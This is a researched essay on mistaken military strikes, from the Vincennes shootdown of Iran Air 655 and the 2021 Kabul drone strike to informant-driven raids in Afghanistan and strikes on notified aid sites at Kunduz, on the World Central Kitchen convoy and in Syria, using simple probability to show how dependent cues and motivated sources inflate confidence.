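According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's chief historian, an officer had a sailor check the airline timetable for a scheduled flight, and the sailor found none. The timetable was correct, but the sailor was trying to match an exact time, and Iran Air 655 had left 27 minutes late. The room was also dark, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

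### The climb that became a dive

In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, an operator reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude, but the tapes show that it never did. The table compares the tapes with what some operators told investigators.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude an operator recalled (feet) |
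|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

These operators remembered the aircraft as higher than it was when it was far away and lower than it was when it was near, so they recalled a climb as a dive. Others recalled figures close to those on the tapes, and a few did not notice any descent.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. The operator who reported the descent was sure he was watching an F-14 that ignored warnings, and an attacking F-14 might well descend.

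But Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the operator, who was calling out the distance about once a mile, gave only that figure or confused it with the altitude. A listener expecting thousands of feet would take "eleven, ten, nine" to mean that the aircraft was descending. The ship did not record this internal circuit, so nobody can check what the operator said.

The displays made either mistake easier to make. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed that they also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

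Some of the crew's memories probably formed after the event. One controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty found was the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell. The crew's mistaken figures became the first official account. Crowe initially told the public that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the mistaken account because several witnesses agreed on it.

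### One track number, two aircraft

Another explanation for the reported dive involves the numbers that ships give to radar contacts. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over a data link as 4131. The cruiser's computer correctly matched the two reports to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship *Manchester* reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away under the number 4474.

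In Cox's account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, the track number he remembered, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. That answer described a US Navy jet returning to its carrier.

Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not answer the objection that somebody used the old number after it had passed to another aircraft. Dotterway (1992), a US Air Force captain, compared the witnesses' figures with the tapes in his thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, and found support for Rogers's version.

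The speeds also support this explanation. The airliner was flying at about 385 knots when the ship fired, but the crew's report that day gave 445. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. But the same readout would have shown that 4474 was 110 miles away, so anyone who mistook its speed for the approaching aircraft's must have overlooked the distance.

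A 1993 critique from the U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers announced his intention to fire before 4474 reappeared. That is a good argument that the second 4474 did not prompt the announcement, but Rogers then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point where he had said he would shoot, and did not decide to fire until about a minute later. The second 4474 could have influenced that final decision, though it cannot explain the earlier F-14 label.

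Computers could reduce this risk for people who remember an aircraft's old number by leaving that number unused for an hour, or by showing a notice that the aircraft has a new number when someone requests the old one.

### Silence as evidence

Rogers also relied on the pilot's failure to answer warnings, which the *Vincennes* sent on the military and international distress frequencies. But the task force's briefing for newly arrived ships said that on the military frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft", so silence there could not help distinguish a fighter from an airliner.

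The ship then repeated the mistaken label in its warnings on the military frequency, addressing an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". No airline pilot would think those warnings were meant for him. On the international frequency, the ship addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed. Fogarty judged this wording ambiguous, and thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor that frequency. According to the Naval Institute critique, the Navy later acknowledged that only one warning was unmistakably meant for flight 655. The *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

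The ships also detected no radar signals from the aircraft. To the crew of the *Vincennes*, this was consistent with an F-14 flying with its radar off. David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, had also received the F-14 identification, but he judged the aircraft no threat because it was fairly slow, was climbing, emitted no detectable radar signals and did not react when he pointed a missile-guidance radar at it.

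Carlson had an easier job, since he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for his ship. But he showed that a captain given the wrong label could still reach the right decision by looking at the altitude. He told nobody on the *Vincennes* because he assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser knew something he did not. About two minutes before the launch, an officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

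### How much the errors mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether Rogers would have fired without the errors. Crowe thought he would have, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in Aegis.

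Crowe's argument is weaker than it looks because the label "assumed hostile" was not based on evidence about this aircraft. Local directives applied it to everything that took off from Iran, including scheduled airliners, and Crist ordered a correction. Crist also faulted the captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed on the report that the plane was descending although the readout in front of him showed it climbing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the one administrative censure that followed.

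Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what he was told and how little time he had. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Critics reply that he helped create the time pressure. According to the Naval Institute critique, after one of the gunboats fired at his helicopter, he steamed towards them at top speed for half an hour, and they turned towards him only after he had permission to shoot.

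The *Vincennes* was in Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Fogarty recorded this in his report, but according to Cox, the Pentagon at first kept it out of the public version. Crowe, who had said the ship was in international waters, later admitted the mistake. Rogers continued to deny it.

The critics make a fair point about the fight with the gunboats, but a less reckless captain could still have received the same false reports. Iran maintains that the United States shot down the airliner deliberately. However, about 25 minutes after the launch, the crew of the *Vincennes* was still telling headquarters that it had shot down an F-14, which is evidence against Iran's claim.

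### Eight hours behind a white Toyota

In August 2021, US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport when a suicide bomber there killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans. Three days later, a strike team in Qatar was looking for the next attacker. According to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, the team wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi as a threat and followed him as he drove around the city. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation.

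Ahmadi drove a white Toyota Corolla, and the team believed it was the car described in intelligence about an imminent attack. The more white Corollas there were in Kabul, the less this match proved. The team also linked him to a suspected Islamic State safe house. Later, it thought the containers he was loading were explosives. The New York Times reconstructed his day and found that the containers held water.

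The strike hit the car at Ahmadi's home. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, lists the dead as Ahmadi, his sons Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10, his cousin Naser, 30, and five more children aged two to seven.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and found that video from two minutes before the launch showed one child in the compound. Said told reporters that the team "100% did not pick up on the child" at the time, CBS News reported. The team was supposed to be looking for civilians too, although a reviewer who knows the outcome and can pause the video will notice things that someone watching live for a bomber would miss.

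Said attributed the strike to mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He pointed out that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had hours. The team still had far longer than Rogers, who had less than four minutes, but the extra time did not prevent the mistake. Over eight hours of surveillance, the team seems to have gathered more and more apparent confirmation of its suspicions about Ahmadi.

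### When eight cues amount to one

The odds rule used for matching records also shows how this can happen. Suppose a watched driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being an attacker. The crew notices eight suspicious signs, each three times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent driver. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, raising them from 1:999 to about 6.6:1, a probability of 87 percent.

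But suppose all eight cues reflect a single fact, such as the driver's stop at a house the crew suspects. The next building he visits, the bag he picked up at the house and the man who gets into his car all look suspicious because of that stop. These cues then add nothing to the first, and the odds rise only threefold, to 3 in 999, a probability of 0.3 percent.

| Independent facts behind the eight cues | Probability that the driver is an attacker |
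|---|---|
| 8 | 87% |
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

To avoid counting a fact twice, an analyst should ask how much more likely each new cue is for an attacker than for an innocent person *who has already shown the earlier cues*. In symbols, the second cue multiplies the odds by

P(cue 2 | attacker, cue 1) ÷ P(cue 2 | innocent, cue 1).

If the first cue already accounts for the second, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

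Confirmation bias can make cues dependent even when the events are unrelated. Suppose an analyst with no prior opinion would call 60 percent of an attacker's actions suspicious and 20 percent of an innocent driver's, which gives the ratio of three used above. An analyst who is convinced the driver is an attacker calls 95 percent of an attacker's actions suspicious and 90 percent of an innocent driver's, so the ratio falls to about 1.06. If an unbiased analyst judges the first action and a convinced one judges the other seven, eight suspicious cues raise the probability to only 0.4 percent.

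The convinced analyst also produces far more cases that look certain. That analyst will label the next seven actions suspicious for 48 percent of innocent drivers whose first action looked suspicious. If seven unbiased analysts each judged one of those actions without knowing about the others, only about 1 in 78,000 of these drivers would get all seven labels. A long, unbroken list of suspicious acts is therefore weak evidence if the same person, or people who talked to one another, labelled them all.

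These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the military knows how many cues the team in Qatar counted or how it weighed them. The *Vincennes* case is better documented. Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the captain's decision. Several of them, including the take-off from Bandar Abbas, the course towards the ship, the closing distance and the fairly low altitude, have one innocent explanation. A scheduled flight had just left that airport on a route that passed almost directly over the ship, and every airliner on that route would have shown the same signs.

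Evidence that could either support or weaken a suspicion deserves more attention than another sign that fits it. On the *Vincennes*, that evidence was the aircraft's altitude, since a climb would have counted against an attack. In Kabul, it might have come from calling Ahmadi's employer or searching the compound video for children. Someone who has not heard the suspicion is best placed to look for such evidence, provided they see the original video rather than the team's description of it.

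### The inspector general's review and its critics

Said came from outside the chain of command that ordered the strike. His team interviewed 29 people and studied the intelligence and messages that the strike team had at the time. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, but found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Central Command had already reviewed the strike and reached largely the same conclusions, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias, The Post Millennial reported.

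He did not recommend discipline and left the decision to commanders, who punished nobody. The CIA, by contrast, did discipline staff after the Belgrade bombing. Critics of the Kabul decision can argue that people have no reason to improve a process if nobody is punished for its failures. Defenders can reply that confirmation bias affects conscientious people too, and that an analyst who fears punishment may hide a doubt that came too late. That defence applies better to the people watching the video than to the commanders who designed the process and could have required someone to argue against the identification.

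Outside critics also raised concerns about the method. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticizes Said for repeatedly calling the strike unique and warning against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes. The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Said had a point about the circumstances, since few strike teams work days after a mass killing and during an evacuation. Those conditions explain why the team was quick to suspect an attack, but not why it failed to correct that suspicion over the next eight hours. Other teams that identify people by watching what they do could make the same mistake even with more time.

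The full report remained classified, and the Pentagon released a one-page summary, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* (2021). Some secrecy about sources is reasonable, but a list of the cues with the sources removed would have let outsiders see how many depended on the suspected safe house or the description of the car.

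## Informants with private motives

An informant can deceive a strike team by reporting a personal enemy as a terrorist or by not mentioning that a civilian will be in the room. The crew of the *Vincennes* and the strike team in Qatar misread what they saw, but no one had tried to deceive them.

Armed forces use informants to learn things a drone cannot film, such as whose house a commander will visit tonight. But informants also have debts and feuds that a foreign officer on a short posting may know almost nothing about. In an interview on the American public radio station SDPB (2022), the journalist Azmat Khan said that some sources in Afghanistan gave bad intelligence for money, and that competition for US military contracts led to some killings of local elders.

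### The raid on Azizabad

On the evening of 21 August 2008, US troops and Afghan commandos set out for Azizabad, a village in Herat province in western Afghanistan. They wanted to capture or kill Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander who organised roadside bombings. The tip came from two Afghans whom an Army sergeant referred to as Romeo and Juliet, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010). They told the sergeant that Sadeq and other Taliban would meet that night at the home of Reza Khan, a local strongman. A US officer said that Reza Khan was Sadeq's uncle. Later the pair phoned to say that Sadeq had arrived. They were passing on word from someone whose identity the published report redacts.

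The tip brought the troops to Azizabad, but their commander called for air support because they came under fire as they approached. An AC-130, a transport plane fitted with heavy guns, fired on the village for about two hours, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb.

Reza Khan's family had a violent feud with another supplier of guards to Shindand airbase, about two kilometres from the village. In 2007 ArmorGroup, a private company protecting a US Air Force construction project there, recruited guards through two warlords, Timor Shah and Nadir Khan. Its staff called them Mr White and Mr Pink, after characters in the film *Reservoir Dogs*. That December, Nadir Khan shot Timor Shah dead. The construction firm's security manager compared the shooting to a mafia killing for "a bigger piece of the pie".

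After the killing, Timor Shah's brother, Reza Khan, took over as ArmorGroup's supplier, and the company dismissed Nadir Khan's men. By the summer of 2008, a sister company was also paying Reza Khan about $12,350 a month for guards, vehicles and other staff on a UN mine-clearance project. Besides the feud, Nadir Khan now had a financial reason to want Reza Khan gone.

Reza Khan died in the raid, along with seven guards who worked under the US and UN contracts. The senior Army intelligence officer at the nearby base told the committee he had not known that Reza Khan supplied guards to the airbase.

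### How many civilians died

The US military at first denied that any civilians had died. Four days after the raid, a UN team interviewed residents, who gave the names, ages and sex of the dead. UNAMA's *Special Representative Kai Eide on civilian casualties caused by military operations* (2008), a statement from the UN mission in Afghanistan, put the civilian death toll at about 90. A week later, CENTCOM's *Coalition* (2008) gave a much lower figure. After video of the bodies appeared, Brigadier General Michael Callan led a second US inquiry, which raised the military's count.

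| Investigation | Civilians killed | Fighters killed |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, August 2008 | About 90, including 60 children and 15 women | None reported |
| First US inquiry, September 2008 | 5 to 7 | 30 to 35 |
| Callan inquiry, October 2008 | 33 | 22 |

Callan said the higher counts relied on villagers with financial or political interests. The concern was reasonable, since CBS News pointed out that relatives of the dead received condolence payments. But Human Rights Watch's *Investigation into US Airstrikes in Azizabad, Shindand district, Afghanistan* (2009) found errors in Callan's method. He assumed that each grave held one body, while villagers, investigators and Afghan officials said some held several.

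The UN's figure is probably closer to the truth. Some of the 15 men it counted may have been fighting, and Afghanistan's human rights commission thought 13 men might have been. But the UN's count of women and children alone is more than twice Callan's total for all civilians.

### Whether a rival sent the tip

Afghan officials told CBS News that a rival of Timor Shah's, whom they called Nader Tawakal (presumably Nadir Khan), had given US forces false information. According to IPS, a news agency, the Afghan human rights commission also blamed a former business partner of Timor Shah's who still held a grudge against the family. A manager at ArmorGroup's sister company wrote that a member of Nadir Khan's militia had pointed out the house, but the manager was repeating what others believed. These accounts may not be independent, since several could come from the same talk in the district.

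In February 2009, an Afghan court convicted Nadir Khan of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death, but a later ruling overturned the verdict. Callan had already called the feud explanation "disingenuous, without merit". He said his evidence disproved it, but the military refused to release his full report. Some of Human Rights Watch's military sources found the explanation credible.

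The Senate committee accepted that Reza Khan was hosting a Taliban meeting. An Army sergeant had heard from a single source that he passed contract money to Taliban commanders. After the raid, troops found anti-tank mines, thousands of rounds of ammunition and rough sketches of what looked like the airfield. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The first US inquiry treated an access badge for a nearby base as a sign of a planned attack, but airbase guards would have had badges anyway. Guards caught up in a deadly feud might also fire on armed men arriving at night, although the mines are harder to explain.

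There is also evidence against the tip. The troops detained five men as suspected Taliban, and all five were later released without charge. Investigators in the first US inquiry thought Sadeq was probably among the dead. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2010), leaked US records mention a Taliban commander of the same name operating in the region that October, November and December. Sadeq may have escaped or never been there, or the later reports may concern another man.

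The feud, the contracts and the informants' tip are well established, but Nadir Khan's responsibility for the tip is not. Both explanations could be true, because a rival who wants his enemy dead can report a real Taliban meeting.

US troops also suspected Nadir Khan of Taliban ties and had proposed him as a target that spring. NATO's headquarters rejected the proposal for lack of reports from human sources. Meanwhile, Reza Khan had been telling ArmorGroup staff that Nadir Khan was behind attacks in the area. Informants had given the military sufficiently detailed reports about Reza Khan, and he was the suspect who died.

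### The convoy to Karzai's inauguration

On 20 December 2001, two days before Hamid Karzai's inauguration as interim leader, US gunships and fighters destroyed 10 to 12 vehicles in eastern Afghanistan. About 60 people died, according to DW's *Attack on Convoy Causes Confusion* (2001). American officials said the convoy was carrying Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders, but survivors said it was taking tribal elders to the inauguration.

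General Tommy Franks denied this and said his aircraft had attacked only after someone fired surface-to-air missiles at them (*The Independent*, "US general defends attack on Afghan convoy that killed 65"). But *Dawn* reported the following spring that Karzai had called the attack a mistake that killed innocent elders. Karzai's statement carries some weight because he depended on American support and had little to gain from contradicting Franks.

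Villagers told The Independent that a warlord, Pacha Khan Zadran, had misinformed the Americans because he had a grudge against members of a nomadic clan in the convoy. They said his men had blocked the main road and forced the vehicles onto a remote mountain pass. RFE/RL (2002) reported that survivors also described a roadblock his fighters had manned minutes before the bombing.

If this is true, Zadran both made the accusation and caused the behaviour that seemed to confirm it. An aircrew that had heard about an al-Qaeda convoy would have seen a line of vehicles taking a back road at night. The crew would have been wrong to count the route as separate evidence, as with the dependent cues in the Kabul surveillance.

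The attack and the deaths are certain, and Franks confirmed that his forces acted on intelligence. But the claim that Zadran supplied that intelligence rests on the word of his rivals, who had motives of their own. Nine days later, US aircraft bombed a village in the same region, and survivors again blamed a tribal rival. In that case, Dawn reported that there was a stockpile of ammunition, so even a malicious tip might have been partly true.

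### The deputy governor of Marib

Allied governments can have private motives too. In May 2010, a missile killed Jabir al-Shabwani, deputy governor of Marib province in Yemen, and several bodyguards. He was at a farm negotiating with Muhammad Said bin Jardane, an al-Qaeda operative. Long War Journal's *Yemeni airstrike kills deputy governor, al Qaeda operatives* (2010) reported bin Jardane's death, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Tribal Resistance and al-Qaeda* later said he was wounded but escaped.

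The United States based the strike on intelligence from Yemen's government, according to Naharnet's *U.S. Officials Fear They were 'Played' in 2010 Yemen Strike*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Al-Shabwani's relations with the family of President Ali Abdullah Saleh had soured, and US officials came to suspect that Yemen had used them to remove him.

A senior Yemeni official said the government had not known al-Shabwani would be there. Al-Shabwani's father replied that the government knew "because they sent him there", according to Newser's *US Thinks Saleh Tricked It Into Killing Rival*. Both could be right, since the office that arranged the talks may not have told the office that passed on the intelligence. Airwars notes that the Journal also suggested incompetence.

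Al-Shabwani's death and his negotiations are well documented, but the plot is only a suspicion. If there was a deception, it may have been only an omission. An al-Qaeda operative was at the farm, so an analyst who checked the tip would have found it to be true.

### How much a rival's report is worth

The odds rule from the section on matching records also works for informants. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the odds that a man is an insurgent commander are 1 to 20 before any tip arrives. A disinterested source would report him 50 percent of the time if he is one, and 1 percent of the time if he isn't. A report from this source multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.01, or 50. They rise to 50 to 20, a probability of 71 percent.

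A rival is just as likely to report him if he is a commander (50 percent), but would also report him 20 percent of the time if he isn't. The rival's report therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.50/0.20, or 2.5, which makes the probability that he is a commander 11 percent. The report is still some evidence, because a rival may know the truth and be glad to tell it.

| Reports received | Chance that the man is a commander |
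|---|---|
| One from a rival | 11% |
| The same rival's claim, arriving through two people | 11% |
| Two from rivals who know and decide separately | 24% |
| One from a disinterested source | 71% |
| One from a rival and one from a disinterested source | 86% |
| Two from separate disinterested sources | 99% |

If an officer hears one rival's claim from two people and mistakes them for separate, disinterested sources, he will be 99 percent sure of the claim when he should be only 11 percent sure.

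### Grading the source and the report

Many Western armed forces mark each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
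| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The two marks are separate because a reliable source can pass on a silly rumour and a liar can tell the truth. F and 6 mean that there is too little information to judge, not that the source or the report is bad. These grades are normal for a new informant.

A single letter grade for reliability is a poor guide to a source's private motives. A man who has reported accurately on strangers for years may deserve a B, yet lie about the family that killed his brother. His overall record doesn't show that his false reports are concentrated on his enemies. Payment creates a different problem, because a source paid for each tip has a reason to exaggerate about anyone.

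The top credibility grade, 1, is also only as good as the confirmation behind it. Human Rights Watch reported that a new directive for forces in Afghanistan in December 2008, a few months after Azizabad, stressed the need for two corroborating intelligence sources. That rule helps if an officer finds out how each source got the information. Romeo and Juliet were two people, but they came to the sergeant together and relayed news from someone else. They might have learned of the meeting separately or heard about it from the same person.

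A summary can leave out a report's grade and its source. Suppose an officer files a report, graded F3, that a rival's cousin expects a Taliban commander at a certain house. A colleague or an AI summariser may shorten this to "Taliban commander expected at house" for a briefing. A commander who reads only the short version may assume the source is disinterested and believe the tip has a 71 percent chance of being right, when it should be 11 percent.

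### What an AI agent could check

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can search files and use software over several steps, could look for people who would gain from a strike by searching contracts, land disputes and reports of local killings for links between the informant and the target. In the Azizabad case, ArmorGroup's files described the feud in detail. But the Senate Armed Services Committee found that the Pentagon's register of contractor staff had no information on the company's guards at Shindand and did not list the contract. An agent that searched only the register would have found no conflict of interest and might have wrongly concluded that none existed.

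An agent could also compare a source's earlier tips with what troops later found, keeping tips about the source's enemies separate from the rest. This works only if someone recorded the outcomes correctly. If the military counts nearly every man killed in a raid as a fighter, as the first Azizabad inquiry did, it records a false tip as a success and raises the informant's grade.

The agent could look for signs that reports share an origin, such as the same unusual phrase, the same mistake, or arrival soon after the sources have phoned each other. It could not detect a conversation at a mosque or an unrecorded cash payment. It also could not determine what a source intends or why a government has left a name out of its report. It could still prompt an officer to ask someone outside the quarrel who else will be there.

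## Notified aid sites that were struck anyway

Aid organisations often tell armed forces where their hospitals, warehouses and vehicles are so that nobody attacks them. These messages are usually called deconfliction notifications. The senders have a strong reason to be accurate, because a mistake could kill their own staff. Yet US forces hit a notified hospital in Kunduz in 2015, Israeli forces hit a notified convoy in Gaza in 2024, and bombs and shells damaged dozens of notified sites in Syria.

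### Five steps from the aid group to the crew

For a notification to prevent a mistaken strike, five things have to happen:

1. The aid group sends the correct coordinates or, for a convoy, the correct vehicles, route and time.
2. A military office acknowledges the message.
3. Staff enter the site in a no-strike list.
4. The list reaches the unit that may fire.
5. Someone in that unit consults it before firing.

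Suppose each step works 95 percent of the time and the steps fail independently. The chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. About 23 of every 100 notified sites would then have no effective protection, even though each office involved could truthfully report a 95 percent success rate. Most of the 23 would never be attacked, but notification would not prevent a strike on one that a crew mistook for a target.

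Making one step perfect raises the total only to 81 percent. If a separate emergency phone line stops an attack in 60 percent of the cases where the other steps have failed, the total rises to 91 percent. People in both Kunduz and Gaza used phones this way, but too slowly.

Notifications that work attract little attention, so the well-known failures don't show how often the system fails. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, reported that the UN's list for Yemen had 64,000 sites by late 2018. Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, called the Yemen system "largely effective" and said aid workers could not deliver aid safely without it. His office ran the system, so he was not neutral, but his staff also relied on it when they travelled.

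### The hospital in Kunduz

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in Kunduz, a northern Afghan city that the Taliban captured in late September 2015. On 29 September, MSF again emailed the hospital's coordinates to US and Afghan authorities. According to MSF's review, quoted in CBS 58's *Afghan hospital attack*, the US Defense Department and the US Army both confirmed receipt and assured MSF that the coordinates had gone to the right people. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the coordinates were correct and that the hospital was properly entered in the no-strike database.

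The Washington Times (2016) reported that the planners of the operation to retake Kunduz left the no-strike list out of the plan that was loaded onto an AC-130 gunship's computers. The gunship took off 69 minutes early, and the crew had no time to load more data.

In the early hours of 3 October, US special forces supporting Afghan troops directed the gunship to a building held by insurgents. The coordinates led the crew to open ground, so they looked for a building that fitted the verbal description and settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. At Kandahar in 2001, comparing the coordinates with a description could have exposed the error. In Kunduz, the mismatch between the two was a reason to stop, but the crew relied on the description instead of the coordinates, and it was loose enough to fit both buildings.

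The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram, where staff had another chance to check the list. According to The Washington Times (2015), General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said that headquarters had the list and knew the hospital's coordinates but did not realise that they matched the target's. A simple program could have compared the two sets of coordinates. An operations officer later remembered seeing the hospital's coordinates on a piece of paper at least two days before the attack.

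The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began warning US officials at about 2:19, but the officials did not know at first whose weapons were hitting the hospital. The warnings passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander understood what was happening and stopped the attack at 2:38, about 19 minutes after the first warning.

CENTCOM reported at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the count to 42. The military relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures, so the higher number is an update rather than a competing estimate.

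Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but MSF acknowledged that it did not know what the crew could see or what its commanders were saying. Accurate fire on one building could come from a deliberate attack or from a crew that had confidently picked the wrong building.

The investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody on the aircraft or in the ground force knew the building was a hospital. The investigators were American generals, and much of their evidence is still classified. But their conclusion fits the crew's decision to send the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that could have recognised them, which a crew trying to conceal an attack on a hospital would be unlikely to do.

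Campbell found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM (2016) said this was not a war crime, a term it said was typically reserved for intentional acts. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike used a broader definition that included recklessness. After Kunduz, US forces in Afghanistan began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off and gave MSF the information it needed to contact their command centre directly.

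### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli strikes killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen (WCK), including three British security staff. The team had just escorted lorries of food to a warehouse in Gaza. One of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, and her government appointed Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his report, *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024).

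WCK had sent the Israeli military's aid liaison office a plan with the vehicles, the route and photographs of the staff. The office translated it and passed it to Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza. The command's operations order for the delivery mainly covered the jetty where the food came ashore. The convoy's movements were in an annex sent several hours later, and the details never reached the brigade or its drone operators.

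Binskin could not say whether someone had failed to forward the annex or someone had failed to read it. A better mailing list would not prevent another such strike if officers don't read what they receive.

The plan was also incomplete. WCK required its guards to be unarmed, but at least one locally hired guard fired a gun into the air from the top of a lorry. A brigade officer watching the drone video thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The annex did not mention a gunman, but if the officer had read it, he would have known that the white vehicles nearby belonged to the charity. The plan also became outdated when the convoy left its agreed route, which the Israeli military noticed only later.

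The brigade asked for permission to strike the escort vehicles outside the warehouse. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too close to the aid lorries, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. Then the WCK vehicles drove away, and the brigade staff decided that the order no longer covered them. The operators considered the aid mission over once the lorries had entered the warehouse, according to Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza*.

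The guards had left in another car, heading north. One drone followed it for about three minutes and showed up to four gunmen getting out. But a commander assumed that the gunmen were in the World Central Kitchen (WCK) vehicles, according to the Israeli military's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024). A drone operator also thought he saw a WCK driver put a gun into one of the vehicles, which investigators recognised as a mistake the next morning. The charity's logo was on the vehicles' roofs, but the operators could not see it in the dark.

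The strikes hit three vehicles in four minutes, as survivors moved from the first to the second and then to the third. Binskin attributed the first strike, which probably killed one person, to the misidentification and to disobeying the intent of the division commander's order. The other six people died because the brigade broke Israeli rules by continuing to fire without identifying its targets again. Better delivery of the annex might have saved all seven, but following the rules after the first strike would probably have saved six.

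Before the strikes, the brigade had told the liaison office that it was worried about armed men on the convoy. The office could not reach the convoy and tried WCK's contacts abroad. Eventually the charity's American headquarters texted a worker at the warehouse, who replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the vehicles were hit.

WCK called the strike a direct attack. SBS's *Two officers dismissed as Israel admits 'grave mistake' in aid worker killings* reports that the charity demanded an independent commission after Israel published its findings. Binskin concluded that the Israeli military had not knowingly attacked WCK. He had watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound, so he could not hear what the operators called the vehicles as they fired. He also had no power to compel testimony. The Israeli inquiry he relied on took less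 than three days, and its head had not yet spoken to WCK.

British media reported that a senior brigade officer involved had signed a letter in January calling for limits on aid to Gaza. The letter is evidence of hostility to aid deliveries, but it doesn't show that he knew whose vehicles these were. Binskin left the matter to Israel's military advocate general. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three of higher rank.

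The military also set up a joint cell where the liaison office and Southern Command coordinate aid movements. Binskin also recommended live communication with convoys, markings visible at night, and sharing the GPS positions of aid vehicles with the military. Live positions would solve the problem of outdated plans, but aid workers would have to trust that nobody would use the positions to attack them.

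### Notifications in Syria

OCHA's system in Syria began in 2014. Aid groups could choose to send in their coordinates, which OCHA forwarded to the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey. OCHA expected Russia to inform its ally, the Syrian government, and did not notify the armed opposition. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reprints much of the summary of a UN board of inquiry from 2020, which found that OCHA had passed on the information as received, without checking it.

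Some of the locations that aid groups gave the UN were wrong. *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, a New York Times investigation republished by Asharq Al-Awsat, found that one group had given incorrect locations for 14 of its 19 sites. A pharmacist had recorded them, and in eight months nobody at the UN had asked the group to correct them. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said his country had received 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone, some of them up to 10 kilometres off. He called this "deliberate disinformation". Some of his claims were false, and the errors the newspaper traced look like carelessness, but those errors made it easier for Russia to dismiss the whole list of sites.

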